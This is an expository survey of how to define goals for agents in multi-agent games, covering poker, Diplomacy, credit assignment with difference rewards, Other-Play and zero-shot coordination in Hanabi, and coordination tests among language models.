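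The ranking depended on how often a program cooperated and how much it earned while doing so, both of which depended on who else entered. Littman and co-authors found that a model of the entrants' reasoning, estimated from their behaviour, could explain which strategies won in 2011. A designer who knew the rules of the game but nothing about the other entrants would have lacked the most useful information.

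### Alliances that pay but don't form

Sellers can form an alliance by standing still, but in many games an alliance requires trust. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) studies this with a game called Gifting. Three players each start with five chips of their own colour. On each turn, a player must give one of these chips to another player or discard it. Whoever has the most chips at the end gets a reward of 1, and players who tie for first share it.

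If everyone throws their chips away, all three players tie and earn 1/3 each. Two players who give their chips to each other would earn 1/2 each and leave the third with nothing. But each of them would do even better by accepting the partner's chips and throwing its own away. The alliance is therefore a social dilemma inside a zero-sum game, which Hughes and colleagues call an alliance dilemma. Three reinforcement learners quickly learned to throw all their chips away. When the researchers replaced one of them with a program that copied another learner's moves, that learner began to give chips. It could cooperate with a partner that reliably reciprocated, but it couldn't get another learner to reciprocate.

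To find out how common such dilemmas are, Hughes and colleagues generated 1,000 random symmetric games with three players and two actions. They fixed one player's strategy and checked whether the other two then faced a social dilemma. In 54 per cent of the games, at least one of the eleven strategies they tested produced a dilemma. Their broad definition included cases in which a player defects only for fear that the partner will, and the figure would change if the games were drawn differently. Still, the result shows that the dilemma isn't peculiar to Gifting.

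Their remedy was to let players sign contracts. At every step, each player can propose a partner and an action for both of them, and if two proposals match, the program enforces them. Two learners who could sign contracts reliably tied for first place against one who couldn't. When all three could, they competed to be one of the two who signed. The researchers then replaced enforcement with a penalty of 1 for breaking a contract, and alliances still formed. But the learners had to be pushed into signing during training, because early on they found it safest never to sign. Contracts solve the problem for two players but leave the third worse off. They don't determine which player a designer's agent should ally with, and someone who builds all three agents gains nothing from them, since the players' total payoff never changes.

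### Many-player games that stay easy

The goal remains easy to state in any game where the payoffs that players can guarantee themselves add up to the total available. If everyone plays safe, each player gets at least its guaranteed payoff, and nobody can get more because nothing is left over. All two-player zero-sum games are like this, by the minimax theorem. So are games between two fixed teams, provided that teammates share one payoff and can exchange information freely, since each team can then act as a single player. Brown and Sandholm include Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five, in this group.

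Other classes of games keep only some of the advantages. Hughes and colleagues, citing 2011 work by Yang Cai and Constantinos Daskalakis, note that a version of the minimax theorem holds in restricted classes of many-player games. In these games, each player plays several two-player games at once, using the same action in all of them, and all the players' payoffs add up to zero. Linear programming can find an equilibrium for any number of players.

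But the equilibrium payoffs may still differ. Suppose A must give one coin to B or C, who have no choices to make. A loses one coin either way, so either choice is an equilibrium, but B gets a coin in only one of them. Computing the equilibria of this game is easy but doesn't help B's designer.

### Pluribus and the goal of beating professionals

Six-player poker belongs to none of these easy classes. Brown and Sandholm, who built Pluribus to play it, wrote that Nash equilibrium and other solution concepts have weaknesses outside two-player zero-sum games, which raised the question of "what the right goal should even be". They aimed for a program that consistently beats human players, including elite professionals, in practice, rather than for any game-theoretic solution.

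Pluribus computed an overall strategy by playing against itself with counterfactual regret minimisation. This took eight days on one 64-core server, at an estimated cost of $144 in rented computing. During a game, Pluribus refines the strategy by searching a few moves ahead. The search allows for the possibility that every player may go on to use any of four strategies: the overall one, or versions of it that fold, call or raise more often. It therefore gives a low value to a plan that works against only one of them. None of this guarantees an equilibrium with six players, so the evidence that Pluribus plays well had to come from actual games.

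In the main test, one copy of Pluribus played five professionals at a time for 10,000 hands over 12 days. The 13 participants had each won more than $1 million at poker, and they split $50,000 according to their results. They used fixed aliases and didn't know who else was taking part, which let them study each opponent's habits but must have made it hard to team up. After a correction that removes some of the luck, Pluribus won an average of 4.8 big blinds per hundred hands, a very high rate among professionals. (The big blind is a compulsory bet that sets the scale of the stakes.) The standard error was 2.5 big blinds per hundred hands, so a 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.1 to 9.7. The researchers' one-sided test gave a p-value of 0.028.

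In a further test, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. The program won 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 15 thousandths. The copies had no information about who their opponents were, so they couldn't deliberately team up against the human.

These results are good evidence that self-play can produce excellent six-player poker. They provide much less evidence about what would happen in other games, such as one where two players secretly share their winnings.

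### Claiming an equal share

In *Securing Equal Share*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer a more general goal for such games. In a symmetric game, where every seat has the same actions and payoffs, a player should average at least an equal share of the total. An equal share in the lemonade game is 8.

In the three-player majority game, no fixed strategy guarantees an equal share against all opponents, so the best choice depends on what the opponents do. Each player picks 0 or 1. If all three agree, they get nothing; otherwise the odd one out loses 1 and the other two gain 1/2 each. A player who always picks 0 loses 1 to two opponents who both pick 1, and a player who tosses a coin loses 1/2 on average to any two opponents who pick the same number as each other.

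Ge and colleagues prove that a player can achieve an equal share if all her opponents use the same strategy and don't change it too quickly. If the strategy is fixed, a player who copies it is in the same position as everyone else, so by symmetry she averages an equal share, and her best reply must earn at least as much.

A large gaming site that seats people at random comes close to meeting this condition. Facing n − 1 random opponents there is almost the same as facing n − 1 opponents who all use the site's average strategy. With N people on the site and payoffs scaled to lie between −1 and 1, the expected payoffs in the two cases differ by at most 2(n − 2)²/N, which is 0.0032 for a six-player game on a site with 10,000 users. The site's players as a whole also have little reason to adapt to one newcomer.

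Self-play doesn't train against the players on the site, so it can miss the best reply to them. Ge and colleagues tested this with two opponents who picked 1 in 51 per cent of majority games, which makes always picking 1 the best reply. A program that trained directly against these opponents learned to do this in all 100 runs. Several versions of self-play, including some that started from the opponents' own strategy, wrongly settled on 0 in 42 to 52 per cent of runs, depending on the version.

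The mistake lost only about 0.01 per game, and the researchers had designed the case to make self-play fail. Their own program was just as exploitable, since a hostile pair of opponents could make it lose 1 per game. The experiment still shows that a program trained against copies of itself can fail to get an equal share even when its opponents never adapt.

### One method, two versions of Diplomacy

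The board game Diplomacy tests the same point on a much larger scale. Seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe, and whoever controls 18 of its 34 supply centres wins. All players write their orders and reveal them simultaneously. Only one player can win outright, but units can support another player's attack, and it is very hard to get far without such help. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk and have to signal their intentions through their moves. If a game ends in a draw, a player with C centres scores C² divided by the sum of all players' squared centre counts, so the scores add up to 1.

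Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA on this game without any human data. DORA's neural network estimates V(s), the value of a position s to each player. On each turn the program picks out some promising orders for every player, computes an approximate equilibrium σ of the resulting one-turn game, and updates its estimate by

V(s) ← (1 − α) V(s) + α [r + γ Σ σ(a) V(s′)],

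where the sum runs over the joint actions a, and s′ is the position that a leads to. This is close to minimax-Q, with an equilibrium of the one-turn game in place of its minimax solution. With two players, an idealised form of the method provably converges to a Nash equilibrium of the whole game. With seven, no such proof exists, and the rule doesn't determine which equilibrium σ should be.

For the two-player test, Bakhtin and colleagues used a popular variant in which France plays Austria on the full map. They invited top players of the variant and let them practise against DORA as much as they liked. DORA scored 87 per cent in 26 official games, or 78 per cent after a correction for luck. A program trained to exploit DORA won about 90 per cent of the time, so DORA was far from minimax play, but the researchers could at least measure the shortfall.

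Diplomacy has seven players, so Bakhtin and colleagues compared programs by seating one copy of a program with six copies of another. If the two programs played equally well, the lone copy would get a seventh of the points, or 14.3 per cent. The main opponent was SearchBot. Gray and colleagues had built it by training a network on 46,148 human games and adding search, and it had scored 26.6 per cent against people on a Diplomacy website. The table also includes a program that Bakhtin and colleagues trained by DORA's method, but starting from networks that had learned from human games.

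| One copy of | Six copies of | Score of the lone copy |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |
| Program started from human play | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Program started from human play | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Program started from human play | 2.2% |

DORA and SearchBot each score below an equal share when one copy plays against six copies of the other. The same happens between two runs of DORA that differ only in their random starting point. Skill alone can't explain these results, because a stronger program should score above an equal share when it plays against six weaker ones. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that training probably led to different equilibria. For example, an attack and its supporting order have to match exactly, so a program that expects one way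 of combining them will fail among players who use another.

The scores don't prove this explanation. A lone copy also faces positions that were rare in its training, and its network may misjudge them, as KataGo misjudges rings. Under either explanation, a seven-player program's success against copies of itself is weak evidence of how it will do with other players.

### Staying close to human play

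If the company matters this much, a designer can make it part of the goal. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, did so with a penalty for playing unlike people. They first trained a network to imitate human games, which gives an "anchor" strategy τ. Each player i in training then maximises

uᵢ(π) − λ D(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ),

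where π is the set of all players' strategies, uᵢ is the ordinary payoff, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The distance D, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

D(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ) = Σ πᵢ(a) log [πᵢ(a) / τᵢ(a)],

summed over the actions a. It is zero if the player behaves exactly like the anchor, and it grows large if the player often takes actions that people almost never take. Against a fixed forecast of the others' behaviour, the best strategy gives each action a probability proportional to τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is its expected payoff.

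In the three-plan game, suppose people choose Y 90 per cent of the time and X and Z 5 per cent each. If the row agent thinks its partner is equally likely to choose any plan, it expects a payoff of 3.3 from X, 2.3 from Y and 1.7 from Z, so without a penalty it chooses X. With a penalty of weight λ = 1, it chooses Y about 85 per cent of the time. With λ = 0.1, it almost always chooses X. The penalty steers agents towards the plan most people already choose, and its weight determines how much expected payoff they give up to follow it.

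A high weight also makes an agent copy human mistakes. The researchers therefore drew the weight λ at random from a range of values while training their program, Diplodocus, so that it learned to model other players as both close imitators of people and more calculating players. In actual games, Diplodocus uses a very low weight for its own moves but still predicts that the others will play like people.

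They tested it in a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one program, and the people knew a program was playing but not which player it was. To discourage collusion, the organisers paid participants by the hour rather than by results. Four programs played 50 games each: two versions of Diplodocus, DORA, and BRBot, which had learned the best reply to the imitation network. The ranks below are among the 43 participants with at least five games, and are based on a rating that corrects for the strength of the opposition and the starting position.

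| Program | Average score | Standard error | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% | 4 | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 3 | 32 |

Three expert players then reviewed the games without knowing which program was which. Each picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest program, and each also picked a version of it as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

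Bakhtin and colleagues warn that these margins of error are too large to show that Diplodocus beats the best humans, or even that it is clearly better than BRBot. The much larger gap to DORA supports the view that human data help because the program learns from them which conventions to expect. But the goal then depends on a particular group of people. The rules of Diplomacy don't determine τ, and a program anchored to one community's habits may need new data to play well in another.

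The dependence is greater still in full Diplomacy, where players negotiate by private message between moves. Bakhtin and colleagues note that a program trained only against itself would almost certainly not end up using English. Cicero, which researchers at Meta presented in *Science* in late 2022, combined a language model with the same kind of human-regularised planning. It predicted the other players' moves partly from the conversation, chose its own moves, and wrote messages to fit the plan. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the average of its human opponents. That score covers only Cicero's own results, so it doesn't show how well the players who trusted its messages did.

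## Is the goal easy to state when all agents want the same thing?

Diplomacy players compete for the same supply centres, so they sometimes gain by misleading each other. In a common-interest game nobody can, because every outcome gives all agents the same payoff. If one designer builds the whole team, she can state the goal completely by telling it to maximise the shared payoff.

When all agents receive the same payoff, Nash equilibrium and Pareto efficiency no longer conflict as they did in the prisoner's dilemma. An outcome with the highest payoff is a Nash equilibrium, since no agent can gain by leaving it, and it is Pareto-efficient, since nobody could do better. Worse equilibria may exist, as in the corridor, but the designer can rule them out by comparing payoffs. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) note in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* that such a team can use single-agent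 methods like Q-learning if it acts as one decision-maker.

That decision-maker has to choose an action for every agent at once, though. Eight agents with 20 actions each have 25.6 billion combinations at every step, and agents that observe different things may not be able to share their observations in time. Designers therefore usually give each agent its own policy, and then have to decide which reward to train each policy on.

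### Dividing the payoff among the agents

Suppose three robots search a building, and the team scores one point for each wing that at least one robot covers. Robots A and B are both in the north wing, and C is alone in the south wing, so the team scores 2. If every robot receives the team score as its reward, A and B get as much as C, even though they duplicate each other's work and C covers a wing alone. Working out how much each agent contributed is called the credit assignment problem.

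If the designer instead gives each robot a point for being in any area, A gets one point whether it stays with B or moves to an empty third area. A therefore has no reason to move, even though moving would raise the team score to 3.

A difference reward avoids both problems. It is the team payoff minus what the team payoff would have been without agent i:

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ),

where z describes what all the agents do, z₋ᵢ is the same situation with agent i taken out, and G is the team payoff.

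| Robot taken out | Team score without it | Its difference reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 |

If A moves to the third area, its difference reward rises from 0 to 1, the same increase as in the team score. In every game, when agent i changes its action and the others don't, Dᵢ and G change by the same amount, because the second term doesn't depend on what agent i does. An agent can therefore raise its own reward only by raising the team's. Wolpert and Tumer described this idea in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999) and called it "wonderful life utility" because it compares the world with one in which the agent never existed.

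Difference rewards make the team's goal easier to learn without changing it. When a robot is rewarded with the team score, its reward varies with everyone's choices. A difference reward removes much of this noise by subtracting the score the team would have received without that robot's action. In *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020) studied a version that instead subtracts the average payoff over the actions the agent might have taken. They proved that, in a standard training method, this version changes each agent's policy in the same direction on average as the shared reward does.

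However, a difference reward is a poor measure of an agent's worth. A and B each earn 0, but the team would lose a point if both were removed. If both respond by moving to the third area at the same time, they will duplicate each other again.

The method also gives little guidance when agents must act together. If lifting a box takes two robots, the first to arrive earns 0, because the team can't lift the box with or without that robot. One remedy is to add imagined copies of the agent and calculate how much they would improve the score, as Moghaddasi (2026) describes in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*.

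A designer also cannot always split the team payoff into a separate score for each agent's action. *COSAC* (2026) uses a game in which two agents pick numbers and earn +1 if both are even or both are odd, and −1 otherwise. If the payoff were the sum of a score for each agent's choice, the two matching cases would have the same total as the two mismatched cases, because both totals would include each agent's score for even and score for odd once. But the matching cases total 2 and the mismatched cases total −2.

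### What difference rewards require

To calculate agent i's difference reward, the designer needs the payoff that would have resulted without agent i. Castellini and colleagues explain that this takes either a known reward function or a simulator that the designer can reset. The designer also has to decide what "without agent i" means, for example whether the agent disappears or takes a default action.

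The second requirement is awkward for teams of language models. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) calculates credit by removing one agent and keeping the others fixed. But *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) points out that the agent that writes the final report then works from unusual input. The difference in results with and without the removed agent therefore also depends on how well the report-writing agent handles the missing contribution.

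Moghaddasi tested exact difference rewards in a simulation where eight agents try to contain a wildfire. The simulator can save its state at any moment, including that of its random number generator, and replay the next step without one agent's work. The burn score measures how long the map's cells burn on average, up to a cap, so lower is better. It was 26.6 per cent when all agents learned from the shared reward and 20.9 per cent with difference rewards. In all eight paired runs, difference rewards did better than both the shared reward and a reward for working near the fire.

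Most environments don't allow exact replays, so a common substitute is a critic, a neural network that predicts the team's total reward for each action an agent might take. In the wildfire simulator, agents trained on credit from a critic did no better than agents trained on the shared reward. The critics predicted the team's total well, with an R² of about 0.9, but the credit they gave to single actions was 9 to 42 times too large. Chance can affect a fire far more than one agent's action does, so a critic can predict the total well and still badly misjudge the small difference one action makes. These figures come from one simulator and may not hold elsewhere, but they show that a well-defined team goal can still be hard to turn into useful feedback for each agent.

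### Ten levers and a stranger

So far, one designer has trained the whole team. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) shows what changes when the designer trains only one of the agents. In its example, two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. If they choose the same lever, both receive its reward, and otherwise both get nothing. Nine levers give a reward of 1.0 and one gives 0.9.

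A program that trains with a copy of itself settles on one of the nine 1.0 levers and scores 1.0 every time. A second designer's program does the same, but nothing in the game distinguishes these nine levers, so there is only a 1/9 chance that both programs chose the same one. When the two programs play together, they average about 0.11. If both designers had chosen the 0.9 lever, their programs would have scored 0.9 every time.

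Maximising the shared payoff doesn't lead to this lever, because it pays 0.9 when 1.0 is available. Pareto efficiency rules it out for the same reason. The designers need a further criterion, as in the three-plan game, even though the players' interests are identical and both designers know every payoff. The separately trained copies of DORA that scored badly together may have had the same problem, though their game also involved rivalry.

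One possible goal is for an agent to do as well as it can with the partners it is likely to meet, which researchers call ad hoc teamwork. If all those partners come from self-play, none will pull the 0.9 lever, so the agent's best choice is a 1.0 lever, for an average score of 0.11. The 0.9 lever becomes the better choice once more than about 11 per cent of partners pull it, assuming the rest are spread evenly over the other nine levers.

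Hu and colleagues proposed a different criterion, zero-shot coordination. They assume that the designers can agree on a training method in advance, but can't train their agents together and have no shared names for the levers. They then ask, "what learning rule should these designers agree on?" A rule that leads every agent to the 0.9 lever is much better than self-play by this standard, even though an agent that used it would earn nothing with partners trained by self-play.

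### The Other-Play objective

Write J(π¹, π²) for the expected shared payoff when the first agent uses the strategy π¹ and the second uses π². Self-play looks for the pair that makes J as large as possible. Other-Play, the rule that Hu and colleagues suggest, instead maximises

J_OP(π) = average over φ in Φ of J(π¹, φ(π²)).

Here Φ is the set of the game's symmetries, which are the relabellings that leave the game unchanged. The term φ(π²) is the second agent's strategy after the relabelling φ.

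In the lever game, a relabelling can shuffle the nine 1.0 levers in any way, but it can't move the 0.9 lever, because no other lever has the same reward. If both agents plan to pull a particular 1.0 lever, the shuffle sends the second agent to each of the nine equally often, so J_OP is 1/9. If both plan to pull the 0.9 lever, J_OP is 0.9. Other-Play therefore chooses the 0.9 lever.

Designers can keep their usual training program and show each agent its own randomly relabelled version of the game in every round of training. To do this, they need to know the game's symmetries, which are computationally hard to find, as Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) point out in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) presents a way to learn approximate symmetries.

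### What may the designers agree on?

Hu and colleagues argued that no rule the designers could share would do better than Other-Play. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021), Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues found that this argument fails when several incompatible strategies maximise the Other-Play objective.

In one example, two agents each choose between two identical levers, over two rounds. They score 1 if they choose the same lever and −1 if they don't, and after the first round each agent sees what the other chose. In the first round they can only choose at random. If they happen to match, they can match again by both repeating their choice or by both switching. Both plans maximise the objective, with an expected total score of 0.5 over the two rounds. But if one agent plans to repeat and the other plans to switch, their expected total is −0.5.

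Treutlein and colleagues turned the informal problem into an exact one, the label-free coordination game, to work out which rule would be best. Its players are the designers, who each receive the original game with shuffled labels, train a team for it and keep one agent. These agents then play together. The researchers proved that the best rule is Other-Play with a tie-breaker, a function that ranks the remaining strategies in the same way for every designer. They built one from a neural network with random weights. Designers who use the same random seed get the same network, and each picks the strategy that the network scores highest.

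This solution relies on an arbitrary agreement about a seed, and zero-shot coordination was meant to work without such agreements. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the formal problem didn't capture the original aim.

In a second example, even a sensible tie-breaker doesn't help. One agent has an unrelated extra task in a third round, which makes the two agents distinguishable. If they fail to match at first, every strategy that is optimal under Other-Play has one particular agent switch levers. Which agent switches is arbitrary, so the researchers would prefer both to choose at random again. But choosing at random scores lower under the Other-Play objective, so no optimal rule would learn it.

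Some researchers have suggested that designers should be free to share high-level ideas but not seeds, parameters or code, though they admitted that this distinction is vague. "Repeat what worked" seems like an idea and a seed seems like a detail, but nobody has defined the difference precisely, so the goal remains partly unspecified even when all agents share one payoff.

In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether smaller differences between designers matter. They wrote 22 versions of Other-Play, with different networks and training settings, for a cooperative game called Yokai. Among the 11 versions that played well enough with their own training partners, agents scored 4.89 on average with separately trained partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions. These details therefore seem to matter little, at least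 in this game. But one team wrote all the versions, so the test can't show whether independent designers would interpret the same idea the same way.

### Hanabi, Overcooked and human partners

Most research on this problem has used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Together they build a stack for each of five colours, in order, for a maximum of 25 points. Players have a limited supply of hints, each of which tells a partner which of her cards have a certain colour or number. The third mistake ends the game. Good teams use conventions that give a hint more than its literal meaning.

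Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods. They started from SAD, at the time the leading reinforcement-learning method for Hanabi, and applied Other-Play by shuffling the colours. Some agents also practised the extra task of predicting whether each of their cards was safe to play or discard. The table compares self-play scores with cross-play scores, which come from pairing agents trained separately with the same method.

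| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with extra task and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All four methods look equally good in self-play. In cross-play, the plain SAD agents misread each other's hints. For example, one agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second card". Other-Play helps a lot, but so does the extra task, which has nothing to do with symmetry. SAD with Other-Play still has a gap of more than 8 points between self-play and cross-play, and Treutlein and colleagues suspect that ties between incompatible strategies explain part of it.

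The researchers then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with their best Other-Play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and did worse on three. Under the usual rules, a third mistake would have reduced the score to 0, but here players kept their points. A third mistake occurred in 45 per cent of games with the Other-Play agent and 85 per cent with the self-play agent. The self-play agent came from a group that averaged 20.99 in cross-play, so a high score with other programs didn't carry over to people.

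Overcooked, a video game in which players cook together in a cramped kitchen, had already provided similar evidence. Micah Carroll and co-authors showed in 2019 that self-play agents failed with human partners in the game, according to *The Convention Gap* (2026). They instead trained an agent as the best reply to a model of human play. This is closer to ad hoc teamwork than to zero-shot coordination because it needs data about the partners.

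*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) applies the same approach to testing. It uses more than 100,000 human games of Hanabi to build programs that stand in for human partners, so researchers can test new agents without recruiting people each time.

### A simpler method that sometimes works

The best recent cross-play results in Hanabi come from a small change to ordinary training. Many reinforcement-learning programs receive a bonus for keeping their choices random, which helps them explore. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) proved that if this bonus is large enough, an idealised form of training reaches the same strategy from any starting point, and that this strategy respects all the game's symmetries. After training, the agent always takes its most likely action.

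With a larger bonus than usual, a standard method achieved almost perfect cross-play in Hanabi and beat all the earlier specialised methods. A larger bonus also improved cross-play in Overcooked. The designers don't need to know the symmetries. Some of self-play's earlier failures may have been due to training settings that nobody had varied enough.

The method doesn't always find a good strategy. In Yokai, a bonus large enough to make all training runs agree produced very poor play. The lever game shows how this can happen. With a partner who chooses almost at random, each 1.0 lever is worth about 0.10 on average, and the 0.9 lever about 0.09. An agent that learns with this partner and then takes its best option pulls one of the 1.0 levers, so two such agents again average about 0.11.

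### Language models can read the labels

People rarely have to choose among options as alike as ten unlabelled levers. Two friends who lose each other in New York may both go to a famous landmark, although the payoffs don't favour it over other meeting places. Language models read a description of the game in words, so they could also use clues such as a landmark's fame.

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tests this with several small games. In one, Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns them 10 points each, and a wrong one loses them 10 each. Alice can turn a light on or off with no penalty, or remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, at a penalty of 5 points. If they had agreed on a code for the light, they would earn 10. Without one, a guess based on the light earns 0 on average, so Alice should remove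 the wall, which guarantees 5.

Pairs of different leading models scored well below 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro turned the light on for "cat", but GPT-5.2 read the light as "dog". Each described its own code as the usual or natural one. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, made the safe choice. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the wall more often. But the newer GPT-5.6 Sol chose it far less often than GPT-5.2 did, so greater general ability doesn't reliably help.

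Labels can also create disagreement. In a variant of the lever game, one lever has a slightly higher payoff than the others, at 1.01, and a big red arrow marks a different lever. Players could reasonably coordinate on either lever. The programs Gemini 3 Pro wrote for this game reliably chose the lever with the higher payoff, while those Claude Opus 4.5 wrote chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs.

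In full Hanabi, mixed teams of language models don't seem to collapse as SAD did. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points with copies of itself and o4-mini 11.3, and teams that combined them scored in between. This is preliminary evidence from two older models, whose self-play scores are far below SAD's 24.

Hayler and colleagues also tried the equivalent of a shared learning rule by giving every agent a short written instruction to avoid plans that depend on an arbitrary convention. With this instruction, the models consistently removed the wall. The instruction lowered the failure rate in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five of nine for GPT-5.2. But in games where the agents had time to develop a convention as they played, it led them to keep taking the safe option instead.

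## What can replace winning as the measure of a good agent?

Whether Hayler and colleagues' instruction made the language models better agents depends on which games and partners we use to judge them. In a two-player zero-sum game, we can answer such questions by measuring exploitability, which compares every program with the same minimax play. For other games, researchers have proposed various standards, including tests with a chosen set of partners and mathematical conditions on how an agent learns.

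### Five agendas and two replies

Among the field's often unstated aims, Shoham and colleagues could make sense of five separate agendas:

- Computational: use learning to calculate a property of a game, such as an equilibrium.
- Descriptive: find models that match how people, animals or organisations learn.
- Normative: work out which learning rules are in equilibrium with each other, so that no player would gain by switching to another rule.
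- Prescriptive and cooperative: find out how agents with a common payoff should learn, so that the team does well.
- Prescriptive and non-cooperative: find out how one agent should learn to earn a high reward among others who may also be learning.

The same algorithm can do well on one agenda and badly on another. Fictitious play, for example, counts how often the opponent has used each action and plays the best reply to those frequencies. If an opponent at rock-paper-scissors has thrown rock, scissors, paper, rock and paper, the frequencies are 40 per cent rock, 40 per cent paper and 20 per cent scissors, and the best reply is paper. George Brown proposed the algorithm in 1951 for computing equilibria of zero-sum games, and it works for that. It is poor advice for a contestant, because anyone who knows the rule can predict the next throw.

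Shoham and colleagues noticed that most results concerned two agents using the same algorithm. Researchers usually asked whether play settled at an equilibrium and paid less attention to what the agents earned. Shoham and colleagues questioned whether reaching an equilibrium was "the pertinent yardstick".

Stone (2007), in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, replied that game theory was too narrow a frame. In simulated robot football, each player has 10 teammates and 11 opponents and makes ten decisions a second with incomplete information. One can describe this as a game, but Stone saw little hope of finding an equilibrium and thought the description did little to help build a good team. He preferred to ask which parts of the problem an agent should learn, such as when to pass. This is a strong objection to game theory as a method, but the goal in football is easy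 to state, since each team wants to beat the other. His other example, auctions, is closer to the problem here. Economists simplified real auctions to analyse them, and bidders then found ways to exploit the resulting designs.

In *What evolutionary game theory tells us about multiagent learning*, Tuyls and Parsons (2007) largely accepted the five agendas but doubted that all research would fit into a fixed set of categories. They compared the field to a stew, in which every ingredient takes on the flavour of the rest. Their own work used replicator dynamics, which model how strategies that earn more than average spread through a population. In one study, traders could bid in a human-like way or use an automated strategy. When the population started evenly split, all traders ended up using the automated strategy under one set of auction rules and the human-like one under another. Counting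 the starting points that lead to each equilibrium gives a rough estimate of how likely that equilibrium is, and so of what traders can expect to earn. This calculation fits the computational agenda, but it also describes how traders adapt and helps a designer choose between the two auctions.

### A game in which learners also teach

Shoham and colleagues used the following game to show why methods for a single learner may not carry over.

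| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

The row player's payoff is 1 higher from Down than from Up, whatever the column player does. But if she always plays Down, an attentive column player learns to answer with Left, and she gets 2 per round. If she always plays Up, he learns to answer with Right, and she gets 3. By playing the worse action, she teaches him to respond in a way that benefits them both, so one can't judge her learning without considering its effect on his.

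The row player can do even better at the column player's expense. If he tracks how often she plays each move, he prefers Right as long as she plays Up more than a third of the time. If she plays Up only slightly more often than that, she averages nearly 3.67, while he averages about 0.67, less than the 1 he would get if she always played Down. Stone added that teaching works only if the other player is learning. Against a column player who never changes, each round of Up earns her 1 less than Down would.

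### Convergence

The most common criterion in the work that Shoham and colleagues reviewed was convergence to equilibrium. An algorithm meets this criterion if play approaches a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game when all agents use it. At an equilibrium, no agent has a reason to change its strategy, so the system becomes predictable. In a two-player zero-sum game, convergence also determines the payoffs.

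In other games, matching the equilibrium frequencies can hide complete failure. Suppose the two robots in the corridor use fictitious play, and each must pick the same side as the other to pass. Robot A starts as if it had seen B go left 1.4 times and right once. Robot B starts with the opposite counts for A. A goes left, B goes right, and they collide. A's counts are now 1.4 for left and 2 for right, so it goes right next time, while B, for the same reason, goes left. They collide again, and the pattern repeats forever. Over time each robot uses each side half of the time, which matches the frequencies in the corridor's random equilibrium. A researcher who checked only these frequencies would conclude that the algorithm had converged. But these robots never pass each other, while robots that chose at random would do so in half of their meetings.

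Michael Bowling and Manuela Veloso proposed a stricter criterion in 2001, which Shoham and colleagues believed to be the first formal one in AI. The agent must always settle on a fixed strategy, and if the opponent also settles on one, the agent's strategy must be a best reply to it. The colliding robots fail because neither ever settles. The criterion also applies when the opponent uses a different algorithm, and it takes the agent's reward into account.

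But in the teaching game, an agent that always plays Down meets both conditions, because it never changes and Down is the best reply to every fixed strategy. It still earns only 2 against an attentive learner, when it could have earned 3. Shoham and colleagues thought the criterion too weak because many opponents never settle on a fixed strategy, and also too strong because an exact best reply is unattainable unless we limit what the opponent may do.

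### No regret

An agent meets the no-regret criterion if its regret per round, meaning its shortfall against the best single action in hindsight, shrinks towards zero against every opponent. The players' strategies don't have to settle. Such an agent earns at least its security level in the long run and exploits an opponent who keeps favouring one action. Many known algorithms meet the criterion.

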